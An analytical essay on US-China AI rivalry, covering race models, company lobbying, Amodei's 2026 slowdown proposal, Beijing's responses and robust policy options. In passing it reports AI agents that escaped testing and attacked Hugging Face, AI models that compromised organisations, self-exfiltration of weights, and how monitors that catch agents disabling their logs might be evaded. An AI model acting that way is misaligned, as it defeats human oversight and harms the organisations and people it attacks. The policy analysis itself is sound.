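The basic case is a stag hunt, which *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) uses to explain why states that all want peace may still arm. Hunters who work together catch a stag, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Everyone prefers the stag, yet a hunter who doubts that the others will cooperate does better to chase a rabbit. The second case is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by exploiting a partner who cooperates. If the two sides play only once, neither should cooperate, but Jervis notes that the game becomes more like a stag hunt if they expect to keep playing indefinitely.

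Jervis argues that fear of exploitation drives much of the security dilemma. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does, and early warning from verification gives it time to do so.

In the security dilemma, many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less secure. Jervis gives an example from 1949, when Secretary of State Dean Acheson assured the Senate that the NATO treaty was aimed only at aggressors and suggested that any nation that felt threatened by it was showing a guilty conscience. Americans reason the same way when they regard chip controls as purely defensive and take Beijing's complaints about them as proof of bad intentions.

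Jervis also describes a 1903 British army memo about a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and he favoured building. He never considered that neither might build. The race argument has the same gap when people treat the second premise as a fact, because the table then loses the two outcomes in which China shows restraint, and racing beats restraint by 2 to 0.

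### Two models of an AI race

Shared fear may not be enough to make competitors careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that all understand that AI could cause a disaster. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The chance that this AI works properly equals the winner's level of safety, and if it doesn't work properly, it causes a disaster.

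Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the team's "enmity". A team with an enmity of 1 therefore considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The table applies the paper's formulas to teams whose capability ranges from 0 to 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability | Chance if everyone knows every team's capability |
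|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

In the model, the teams agree completely about the danger but still cut corners on safety because each would hate to see another succeed. If governments behave the same way, proof that Xi fears AI would not make a race safe as long as Americans saw a successful Chinese AI as a catastrophe in itself. The model can't show whether a country should race at all, since no team can drop out.

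The effect of information complicates the case for verification. Inspections that reveal whether anyone is racing make restraint safer, but if the race continues anyway, knowing who is ahead can make the race more dangerous.

Katzke and Futerman reach a more hopeful conclusion. They grant that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and argue that racing for it is so dangerous for that very reason. A rival might attack before the project was finished. A system able to defeat any army would threaten its own makers if it escaped control. Even if it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own government. States that understood this would prefer mutual restraint to winning, and so would face a stag hunt, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma.

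In their example, each side gets 10 if both show restraint, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it alone shows restraint. Restraint is then the better choice if the chance that the other side also shows restraint is above 1/9, or about 11%. They therefore think verification could work even if it is far from perfect.

The low threshold depends heavily on the figure of 10, which is only an illustration. A larger problem is the paper's assumption that states are rational and understand the dangers, which is much of what analysts of China disagree about. Chinese leaders who were confident that they could always switch an AI off might prefer winning to mutual restraint. Their payoffs would then be those of a prisoner's dilemma, even if the Americans' payoffs were those of a stag hunt.

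Katzke and Futerman also expect cheating to be easy to spot, because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres. They acknowledge that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could change this. Rendall and colleagues think improved algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) describes traditional arms control as poorly suited to AGI and proposes alternatives such as an "AI cartel".

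### Does pessimism about China fulfil itself?

Jervis observes that a hunter in a stag hunt who voices his suspicions makes the others more likely to desert, because they now expect him to desert first. Critics of American rhetoric about an AI race make a similar argument. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) considered the dangers of talking about a race separately from those of having one.

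Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, has since gone further, concluding that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues, who quote him, agree that China doesn't yet appear bent on such a race, but think it may feel compelled to join one if the story becomes widely believed.

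There is good evidence that American language and policy feed Chinese suspicion. In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, Xiao (2026) writes that talk of "winning the AI race" turned technical questions into questions of national power, and that people in China widely see Washington-led rules and technology alliances as an attempt to contain the country. As a result, both governments first ask whether a proposal for cooperation would help the other side. But this suspicion makes beliefs about China self-fulfilling only if it changes what China does.

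American talk of a race may weaken Chinese advocates of AI safety. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, just as the White House released an AI plan that began by declaring a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for guardrails. This is a single remark, relayed by Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who is critical of the race framing. Two months later, Chinese regulators made preventing loss of control a principle of their safety framework, so the American plan had not silenced the advocates, though it may have made binding rules harder to win.

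The effect on chips is much clearer. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo, who helped translate China's 2017 AI plan, describes how China had responded to American controls by May 2025. Beijing had banned exports of critical minerals, and Huawei was trying to rebuild the country's whole semiconductor supply chain. Triolo concludes that the arms race now looks like a "self-fulfilling prophecy". The controls gave China a strong reason to make its own chips, but it would have wanted them for phones, cars and ordinary AI services even without any interest in superintelligence.

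Evidence that American pessimism has pushed the Chinese state towards superintelligence is weak. Transformer reports that Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, a step Transformer considers necessary for a serious state project, and that the AI+ plan doesn't mention AGI. This is a problem for critics who call the race a self-fulfilling prophecy, because Americans have talked about one since 2017 and, on this evidence, China still hasn't joined it. Rendall and colleagues can answer that they are warning about the future. The closest example of the prophecy coming true may be Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek researcher who felt he had no choice but to join the arms race, though he was reacting more to rival companies than to Washington.

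### The reply that Chinese ambition came first

People who favour racing reply that China did not need US provocation to compete in AI. The State Council published its AI plan in 2017, more than five years before the US imposed sweeping chip controls. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh mentioned China's ambitious goals in a paper they wrote in November 2017. Even the publication Transformer, which describes the race story as overstated, dates American fears of losing to the release of the Chinese plan.

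China's ambition predates the American chip export controls, so the controls didn't create it. But that doesn't mean China was racing to superintelligence, since its planners were thinking mainly of industry and domestic problems. American policy may still have strengthened the ambition. Beijing set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, but many Chinese companies kept buying American chips until the controls made it difficult.

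Critics of race rhetoric have a stronger case when they say that American policy has deepened distrust and pushed China towards self-reliance than when they say it has started a race to superintelligence. But distrust alone could make the race argument's second premise true. In the basic case, if American statements lowered the chance of Chinese restraint from 70% to 60%, they would change Washington's better choice from holding back to racing.

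Too much trust can also be disastrous. Jervis suggests that France may have worsened hostility with Germany in the 1920s by demanding so much security. In the 1930s Britain made the opposite mistake, assuming that Hitler had limited grievances that a fairer settlement would satisfy. Germany's government had changed by then, and a judgment about whether China would restrain itself could become outdated just as quickly.

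## What AI companies tell US policymakers about China

Much of what American officials hear about Chinese AI comes from companies with a stake in what those officials decide. Early in 2025 the Trump administration invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan, and leading developers replied in March. They wrote at length about how close China was to the US in AI and what it might do with a lead, but said little about whether China's leaders feared losing control of AI. Yet the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all signed a 2023 statement that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

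The table gives four companies' positions in 2024 and 2025. Anthropic's and OpenAI's come from their March submissions, and Nvidia's and Meta's come from statements by their chief executives, Jensen Huang and Mark Zuckerberg.

| Company | Claim about China | Main request | Commercial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Could catch up if it gets enough advanced chips | Tighter chip controls; government testing of models | Sells closed models that cheaper Chinese ones undercut |
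| OpenAI | Is determined to overtake America by 2030 and could compel DeepSeek to do harm | Freedom to train on copyrighted material; relief from state AI laws | Faces copyright lawsuits and state regulation |
| Nvidia | Will build its own chips if it can't buy American ones | Fewer limits on chip sales to China | Earned about $17 billion in China in its 2025 financial year |
| Meta | Would steal closed American models anyway | No restrictions on open-weight models | Had built its AI strategy on the open Llama models |

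OpenAI called DeepSeek "state-subsidized, state-controlled" and compared the risk of relying on it to that of using Huawei equipment. Chinese law obliges companies to assist the intelligence services, so it is reasonable to fear that the state could compel DeepSeek to help them. On copyright, OpenAI wrote that if Chinese developers could use any data and Americans could not, the race would be "effectively over". This argument is much weaker as a claim about China, because The New York Times was already suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and the company would have wanted the same legal protection even if China had no AI industry.

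As evidence, Huang cited the fall in Nvidia's share of the Chinese market from 95% to about 50% and the growth of local rivals. He also told CNN in July 2025 that the Chinese military would avoid American chips because Washington could cut off the supply. That looks doubtful, because Reuters had already found tender records showing Chinese military bodies buying small batches of restricted Nvidia chips. Reuters also reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted one of Meta's old Llama models. Meta replied that one outdated model was irrelevant given how much China was spending on AI.

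All four companies agree that China is close behind and wants to lead. They disagree about chips and open models, where their products differ. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between companies with opposed interests usually is, because each can use a strong Chinese rival to argue for something it wants from Washington.

### Anthropic on chips

Dario Amodei made his case for chip controls in two articles in January 2025. He wrote the first, *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025), for The Wall Street Journal with Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. In the second, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he responded to people who thought DeepSeek's success showed the controls were useless.

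Amodei argued that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls every year, and that DeepSeek had roughly followed this trend. Companies respond to falling costs by training better models rather than spending less. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans to need millions of chips by 2026 or 2027, and thought only export controls could stop China from getting that many. Both countries would have such AI if China got the chips, but otherwise the United States might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

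He cited the Chinese government's human rights record and its aggressive behaviour abroad as evidence of its intentions. He said he did not see DeepSeek's researchers as adversaries, but that they answered to that government. This argument doesn't depend on what Chinese leaders think about loss of control, because a government that feared losing control of AI might still use AI it could control to dominate other countries.

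When ChinaTalk asked how someone who had warned about racing could support this policy, Amodei said that the two positions weren't really opposed, because he was worried about a race in which the two countries were equally matched. Anthropic's March submission also supported stronger controls. Semafor's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* noted that this set the company apart from Microsoft and Nvidia. The submission also reported that in Anthropic's own tests, DeepSeek's R1 had answered most questions about biological weapons, even openly malicious ones. These results are good evidence that DeepSeek was missing safeguards, but they don't show much about what Chinese leaders believe.

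Anthropic's position on chips has hardly changed since. Its head of national security policy, Chhabra (2025), told a Senate committee that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. In May 2026 the company again asked for tighter controls, while also supporting safety talks with Chinese experts.

### From outpacing China to pacing the frontier

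Amodei's view of slowing down changed during 2026. In January he argued that democracies must outpace autocracies while taking care to avoid catastrophe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast coming changes*. He wrote that if companies in democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going", and that he could not see how anyone would convince them to stop. By the middle of the year Anthropic was saying that a meaningful slowdown would need leading laboratories in several countries to agree. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* described this as an extremely complex form of arms control.

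*Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) recounts that an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned in September and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Days later, on 12 September, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the essay to which Beijing objected. He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. Both reasons concern AI itself, so his change of mind is not evidence that China had become more cautious.

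He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same access as its employees. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei did not propose to halt training. According to Bauschard (2026) in *The Race to What?*, he thought American companies could slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that, to protect that lead, he asked Washington to keep chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to crack down on smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad. He predicted that these measures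 would "widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years.

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis quickly endorsed a slowdown. Huang had spoken against the idea two days before the essay appeared, according to Parekh (2026) in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*.

Altman's views on China had also moved back and forth. In June 2023 he told a Beijing conference by video that aligning advanced AI would need the best minds from around the world, including China's. Less than two years later, OpenAI's submission described a contest between American-led and Communist-led AI. ABC News reported that by September 2026 OpenAI was calling for cooperation on safety while still restricting access to its products in China. OpenAI had no serious Chinese rival in 2023 but did by 2025, so competition may explain the harder tone better than anything Altman learned about Chinese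 leaders.

### Replies from Beijing and Washington

The *Global Times* said the essay's true aim was to curb Chinese AI and shut China out of global governance. Its editorial also argued that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control in global AI development", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). A state newspaper was thus using the fear of uncontrollable AI to argue against chip controls. The accusation that Amodei was following a "Cold War playbook" had also appeared outside China, in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, which was about an essay he published in June.

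Chinese experts focused on Anthropic's commercial interests. In People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, who takes part in unofficial safety dialogues with Americans, said Amodei wanted to protect his company from open Chinese models. Liu Shaoshan, a researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, argued that an AI company raises its value by presenting itself as "strategic infrastructure", but added that people should still take the long-term risks seriously. China's commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony". Stan points out that this treated one executive's blog post as government policy.

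Guo's remark about fearmongering was ambiguous partly because Reuters had asked about the slowdown and the supposed Chinese threat in a single question, according to the transcript in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026* (2026). Bloomberg then asked the ministry to clarify the remark and to say how China assessed AI risks such as biological weapons. Guo replied in writing the next day that AI's rapid development made it all the more important to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control". He pointed to the new safety framework and said that no country or company could solve the problem alone, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). He neither accepted nor rejected a slower pace. The written reply is probably a better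 guide to the ministry's position, since officials had a day to prepare it.

Trump rejected the slowdown more plainly than Beijing did. He blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger and said "whoever wins AI wins." House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would give China the advantage. Qi (2026) responded in the *Global Times* article *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* that Americans on both sides of the debate wanted to contain China. That is unfair to people who want a slowdown because they fear AI, but Amodei had made the charge easy to make by asking for both a slowdown and the containment of China.

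### Whether the two requests fit together

Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation would look like if Washington wanted Beijing's help with safety while restricting China's computing power. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, called the combination contradictory.

The requests are consistent in the part of the plan that concerns democracies, because a larger lead gives American companies more time to work on safety before China catches up. But Amodei hopes that slowing down might give them "even an extra year or two", and China is only months behind. American companies can't slow down that much and stay ahead unless their lead grows or China slows down too. He expects chip controls to widen the lead over several years but fears a disaster within a year, so in the near term his plan depends more on Chinese cooperation than on chip controls.

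Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He wants Washington to bargain for a mutual agreement by threatening to throttle China's AI. That works only if Washington is willing to ease its restrictions in return, and Amodei doesn't offer to ease them. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described his third step as coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls".

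His supporters could reply that a country falling further behind has more reason to want a mutual slowdown, which would stop the leader from pulling away. The Cold War also shows that rivals can make agreements during an embargo, since Washington and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc throughout the SALT talks. But SALT did not require Moscow to accept second place, and the 1972 limits allowed the Soviets more missile launchers than the Americans.

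The two requests are therefore compatible if cooperation means an incident hotline, which Amodei welcomed in November, or shared methods of testing models. They conflict seriously if cooperation requires China to slow down while the United States keeps widening its lead.

### The accusations of copying

Days before Amodei's essay, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil American models. To distil a model, a developer trains another model on its answers, cheaply reproducing some of its abilities. The agencies named DeepSeek and Moonshot and said that such campaigns formed the core of Chinese companies' strategies. In February 2026, Anthropic had similarly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

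The Chinese Foreign Ministry called the American allegations false and said that China's AI came from self-reliance and open cooperation. The commerce ministry also called them groundless, but added that many AI companies use distillation, according to ABC News. Distillation is common, but Anthropic's complaint was that Chinese companies had used fake accounts to get round its ban on Chinese users.

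If the accusations are true, Chinese companies want to catch up and will break a competitor's rules to do it. This is very little evidence of how they see catastrophic risk, because a developer who feared a catastrophe would want to save money as much as a careless one. Anthropic argues that distilled models often lack the original model's safeguards. A better test of a company's attitude would be whether it spent some of the savings on adding safeguards of its own.

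The accusations also complicate the claim that China would race ahead if Americans slowed down, because the more Chinese progress depends on copying American models, the safer it is for American companies to slow down. Companies that learn from American models would have less to copy if those models improved more slowly. They could still catch up with the frontier, but overtaking it would require much more original work.

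Anthropic also said that month that it had shut down operations, apparently linked to the Chinese government, that used Claude to gather information on Uyghurs in Syria, religious communities and Chinese people abroad. The Chinese Foreign Ministry said it was unfamiliar with the specifics and objected to distortions of fact. If Anthropic identified the users correctly, parts of the state were willing to use American AI for political control, which fits the view that Beijing puts political security first.

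### When an interested claim is true

Anthropic has a lot to gain from the policies it wants, because a slowdown that kept companies in their current positions would benefit the leader. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that when Anthropic asked everyone to slow down, it was preparing to sell shares to the public, had told investors of a potential $30 trillion market, and was ahead of OpenAI. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "commercial advantage".

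The companies can fairly answer that a claim may be true even if the person making it profits from it. They also see things that outsiders can't, such as attacks on their own systems. And Anthropic has sometimes acted on its position on China against its own financial interests. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership worldwide. An executive told the Financial Times that this would cost it hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. That November, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Two months later, The Irish Times (2026) reported, Amodei compared plans to allow advanced chips into China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Someone who cared only about money would probably not have said this about his investor's main product. The ban is weaker evidence of sincerity, since it also made Anthropic's models harder to copy.

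Sincere claims can still be wrong, so they need checking against other evidence. Such evidence supports the claim about chips. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes a Tencent executive calling limited computing resources the "most severe problem" and DeepSeek's founder saying that chip bans troubled him more than money. Neither had any reason to help Anthropic. Feith (2026), a former Trump administration official, also told the Senate that computing power was likely to decide the contest. Huawei's efforts give some support to Huang's claim that China will make its own chips, though his forecast that it will succeed is less certain.

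Amodei's claim that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing" is less well supported. Bauschard objects that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. He adds that Amodei warns of AI escaping human control, yet assumes that the same AI would obey the Chinese state.

Some independent evidence supports part of the claim. US government tests found DeepSeek's models far easier to misuse than American ones, and only half of the leading Chinese developers report safety results with their releases. But these tests concern misuse, and a company that publishes nothing may still be careful. The other part of Amodei's sentence is harder to defend, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were American. In the same essay, he admitted that similar but less severe incidents had happened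 at Anthropic.

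## US policies that hold up whether or not China is serious

American officials have to choose policies without knowing how seriously China takes catastrophic AI risk. They could bet on one of the three readings or look for policies that do tolerably well under all three, even if those policies aren't the best under any of them. Decision theorists call the second approach robust choice.

### A regret table

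A policy's regret is the gap between its score and the best score available under the same reading. In 1951, the statistician Leonard Savage set out the cautious rule of choosing the policy whose largest regret is smallest. The rule doesn't require estimating how likely each reading is.

The scores below are invented. Higher is better for the United States, and the regrets are in brackets.

| Policy | China serious | China has other priorities | China insincere | Largest regret |
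|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing without talks | 3 (4) | 4 (1) | 5 (0) | 4 |
| Unilateral slowdown | 6 (1) | 2 (3) | 0 (5) | 5 |
| Verified reciprocal steps | 7 (0) | 5 (0) | 4 (1) | 1 |
| The same steps if verification fails | 7 (0) | 5 (0) | 1 (4) | 4 |

If China is serious, racing gives up the chance to cooperate with a willing partner. A unilateral slowdown works well if China is serious and slows down too, but it lets an insincere China take the lead. With verified reciprocal steps, each side does something small and checks that the other has done the same before going further. This policy ranks first under two of the three readings of China's position and falls one point short of first under the third.

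That advantage depends on verification. If inspectors miss Chinese cheating, the score for reciprocal steps under the third reading drops from 4 to 1, and reciprocal steps do no better than racing by Savage's rule. The choice then depends again on how likely each reading of China is. For an observer who gives the three readings chances of 20%, 40% and 40%, racing averages 4.2 points, while reciprocal steps average 5.0 if verification works and 3.8 if it fails.

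The rule also has a well-known flaw in that its ranking can depend on which other policies are on the list. If someone adds a joint halt to AI development that scores 9, 1 and 0, the largest regret from racing rises to 6, while the largest regret from reciprocal steps with failed verification stays at 4. Reciprocal steps now beat racing, even though neither policy has changed. The table is therefore better for finding what a policy depends on than for proving that it is right.

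### Seven policies under three readings

Real governments can combine policies. The table gives a rough judgment of what seven of them would gain for the United States.

| Policy | China serious | China has other priorities | China insincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Warnings in both directions | Warnings mostly about foreign AI | A way to explain an accident before anyone retaliates |
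| Exchange of testing methods | Safer Chinese models | Better Chinese tests for misuse | Little, with some risk of leaks |
| Protection of model weights | Fewer models for criminals to steal | The same | A lead that China can't steal |
| Domestic safety rules | Safer American models, and a reason for Beijing to match them | Safer American models | Safer American models |
| Export controls | More time, but less trust | More time, but a lasting grievance | More time, and less to gain from cheating |
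| Conditional commitments | Possible limits on both sides | Narrow deals | Proof of refusal at little cost |
| Research on verification | Limits become possible sooner | Narrow deals become safer | Cheating becomes harder to hide |

Of the seven policies, only export controls could do serious harm if China is sincere, while exchanging tests carries the clearest risk if it isn't.

### The incident channel

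A near miss in spring 2026 shows why even bitter rivals might want a way to report AI accidents. According to a CNN investigation summarised by the Chinese technology site Huxiu, an American special operations analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot's report said the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft were in the air and troops were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the report and saw it was baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment.

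People had believed a false report, and no AI had escaped human control. If the boarding had gone ahead, Washington would have needed to convince Beijing quickly that it was a mistake. That would have been worth doing even if Chinese leaders cared nothing about AI safety.

Existing hotlines have been unreliable in crises. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recounts that American calls went unanswered after the 1999 bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade and the 2001 air collision near Hainan. China also did not use the defence telephone link during Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 or the balloon incident of 2023. Setting up a call on that link requires 48 hours' notice, and an AI agent could do a great deal of damage in that time.

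The new channel may be no better yet. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, describes it as an open line between Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, with no standing body of technical staff. Yang also thinks the Cold War hotline is the wrong model, because a few states own nuclear weapons and keep them in known places, while AI models spread among companies and users everywhere. A line between two capitals can't stop that spread, though it could have helped with the cargo ship, which was a matter between two governments.

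In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose that US and Chinese officials agree on definitions of AI incidents, routinely share information, set procedures for notifying each other, and review each incident afterwards. Subgroups would include technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists. Their model is the two militaries' regular talks on safety at sea, which they think lasted because the scope was narrow and both sides found them useful. But Beijing cancelled those talks after Pelosi's 2022 visit to Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024.

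The channel costs little to run and doesn't slow AI development. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes it as a confidence-building measure rather than arms control, because it is a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other. The main danger is deception. A government that had ordered a cyberattack could blame a runaway agent and use the channel to make the excuse sound official, so American technicians would need to be able to check such a story themselves.

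Bessent supports a US-China channel on AI safety, and hardly anyone opposes it outright. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* argues that the two governments should build such channels now, before the dangers become harder to ignore. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American research group, has developed a method that needs no Chinese help and that Washington would want to use however seriously China takes the risk. Kelly and colleagues describe it as applying the intelligence agencies' experience with early warning to loss of control of AI. Analysts work out which signs would come before a crisis and then watch for them.

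### Which exchanges leak capabilities

Sharing ways to test AI models is riskier than sharing warnings, because a rival can learn from a test how to build a stronger model. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines whether each of four kinds of cooperation would advance AI in general, help a rival catch up, expose secrets or create openings for sabotage.

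| Area | Main danger | How to limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Inspectors learn about a data centre's security, or someone builds in a way to cheat | Check only claims that both sides already know about, and develop the tools openly |
| Shared protocols | A government shapes a standard to suit its own companies | Write down established knowledge and avoid sensitive subjects |
| Shared infrastructure | Someone uses shared computers to build dangerous models | Share testing software before sharing computing power |
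| Evaluations | Testers reveal how to get the most out of a model, or what they know about weapons | Start with subjects that aren't sensitive |

Bucknall and colleagues judge the first two easier than the last two. The problem with evaluations, they explain, is that a developer can improve a product with the same techniques that testers use to find out the worst a model could do. One example is telling a language model to "think step by step", which researchers found made it much better at many tasks.

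The US and China could compare tests for biased or false answers without revealing much, but they would learn little about catastrophic risk. Tests for help with pathogens or cyberattacks matter far more and are much harder to share. The two governments might do better to start with tests of the systems that supervise AI agents. Bucknall and colleagues think this avoids many of the risks of testing models directly. For example, a tester could check whether a monitor detects an agent that disables its logs, without learning how the developer trained the agent, though a hostile government might still learn how to get past the monitor.

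Washington officially favours an exchange. Bessent expected the November talks to cover testing methods and ways of "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told EconoTimes that cooperation might begin with limited technical information that isn't sensitive. McGuire warns that Beijing will use safety talks to seek technology, which is a good reason to keep to that limit but doesn't rule out the exchange.

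### What Washington can do alone

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Protecting them better makes sense whether or not China takes catastrophic risk seriously, since it also keeps models from criminals and makes it harder for an AI system to copy itself out of a laboratory. It would also make it safer for a country to slow down, because the country would lose less if its rival couldn't steal what it had already built.

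Protecting model weights costs money and slows researchers' daily work. It also doesn't prevent distillation, which needs only a model's answers, and it is irrelevant to models whose developers publish the weights. If Zuckerberg is right that China would steal closed American models anyway, that is a strong argument for better security. Bucknall and colleagues think the US and China could cooperate by agreeing on general standards for protecting weights and working on ways for outsiders to confirm that a company meets them, while each country keeps its own defences secret.

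The US can adopt domestic safety rules without China's cooperation. The German Marshall Fund lists several AI systems that went beyond their instructions in the summer of 2026, including Anthropic models that compromised three organisations and a Google model that broke into companies. American rules could address those failures whatever Xi believes. If Chinese leaders are worried about AI risk, the rules would also give them some evidence that Washington is too.

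Opponents say that rules would make America lose its lead, and some would. A month-long release review would barely reduce the lead in research, because a company can keep training its next model while it waits, though it would lose sales. Limits on training would reduce the lead much more. But release reviews come too late to prevent escapes during testing, which is when the agents that attacked Hugging Face got out. Requiring stronger isolation for such tests would address that risk more directly and would probably slow research only slightly.

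The Trump administration already reviews advanced models before release under a nominally voluntary arrangement, according to the German Marshall Fund. Trump has opposed going much further, saying in Shenzhen, "I oppose strong regulations that seek to control and suppress SI", as BigGo Finance reported. Amodei and Sheehan want more done at home, for somewhat different reasons.

### Export controls

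Chip controls do the most good if China is insincere about AI risk. They slow a rival that wouldn't have slowed itself, and they give American companies time they could spend on safety, although nothing requires them to. But if Chinese leaders do fear losing control of AI, restricting chips makes it harder to persuade them that Washington wants safety for both countries.

The policy is still changing. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that under the Commerce Department's November rule on rented chips, data centres abroad must identify their end users if they serve companies from countries such as China and Russia. Chip sales to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries also need additional licences. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, is one source of concern because investigators suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips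 to China.

Many members of Congress want even tighter controls, and the House has passed a bill on remote access. Beijing and Nvidia have both objected to the controls.

Recent sales don't clearly support either side. China is allowed to buy Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip under licence, but Bessent told CNBC there had been few orders because China was trying to build its own chips. He added that China was "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne. Selling more American chips won't keep China dependent if its companies turn down the ones they are allowed to buy, but the controls on better chips still matter a great deal if those companies are years behind.

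The November rule could also help an eventual agreement. Data centres that must identify their customers will have records that inspectors would want, showing who rents large amounts of computing power. Chip export controls work against this because they encourage China to fill its own data centres with Chinese chips, and American regulators have no such records for those data centres.

An export control policy that works whether or not China takes the risk seriously would keep the controls on the most advanced chips and say publicly what would lead Washington to relax them. Without those public conditions, a Chinese leader worried about AI risk has little to gain from cooperating.

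### Promises with conditions

A conditional commitment lets a government offer restraint without trusting its rival. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. A treaty banning such tests followed within two months. Kennedy risked little, because American instruments could detect radioactive debris from a Soviet test and he could then resume testing. Gorbachev halted all Soviet nuclear tests in 1985, but Washington didn't join the moratorium, and Moscow began testing again in 1987.

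The United States could offer to stop its developers from training models above a certain size without an agreed safety test, provided that Chinese developers accept the same rule and inspectors can confirm compliance. China could accept this if it takes catastrophic risk seriously. If it has other priorities, it might still accept a narrower offer, such as a ban on releasing the weights of models that can help make pathogens. If Beijing refused every version, Washington would have learned something while giving up very little.

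Beijing has to be able to believe the offer. A future president could withdraw it, and Trump's public opposition to strong rules makes a promise of American restraint hard to believe now. Amodei's plan comes close to a conditional commitment but offers no relief from chip controls. An informal promise that lapses when the other side breaks it would partly answer the R Street Institute's objection to binding agreements.

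### What inspectors could check

Against an insincere China, reciprocal steps score 4 if they can be verified and 1 if they can't, so research on verification may be more valuable than its small budget suggests. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish verifying a claim from investigating a system. For example, an inspector who only has to confirm or refute a developer's claim that it trained a model on a particular dataset needs to learn much less than an investigator trying to discover what data the developer used.

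Inspectors might check several kinds of claim:

- **Chips:** they could count the chips in declared data centres and check some shipments at random to find any that the owner left out.
- **Computing use:** secure hardware could record how much computing a training run used, if its designers made it hard to tamper with.
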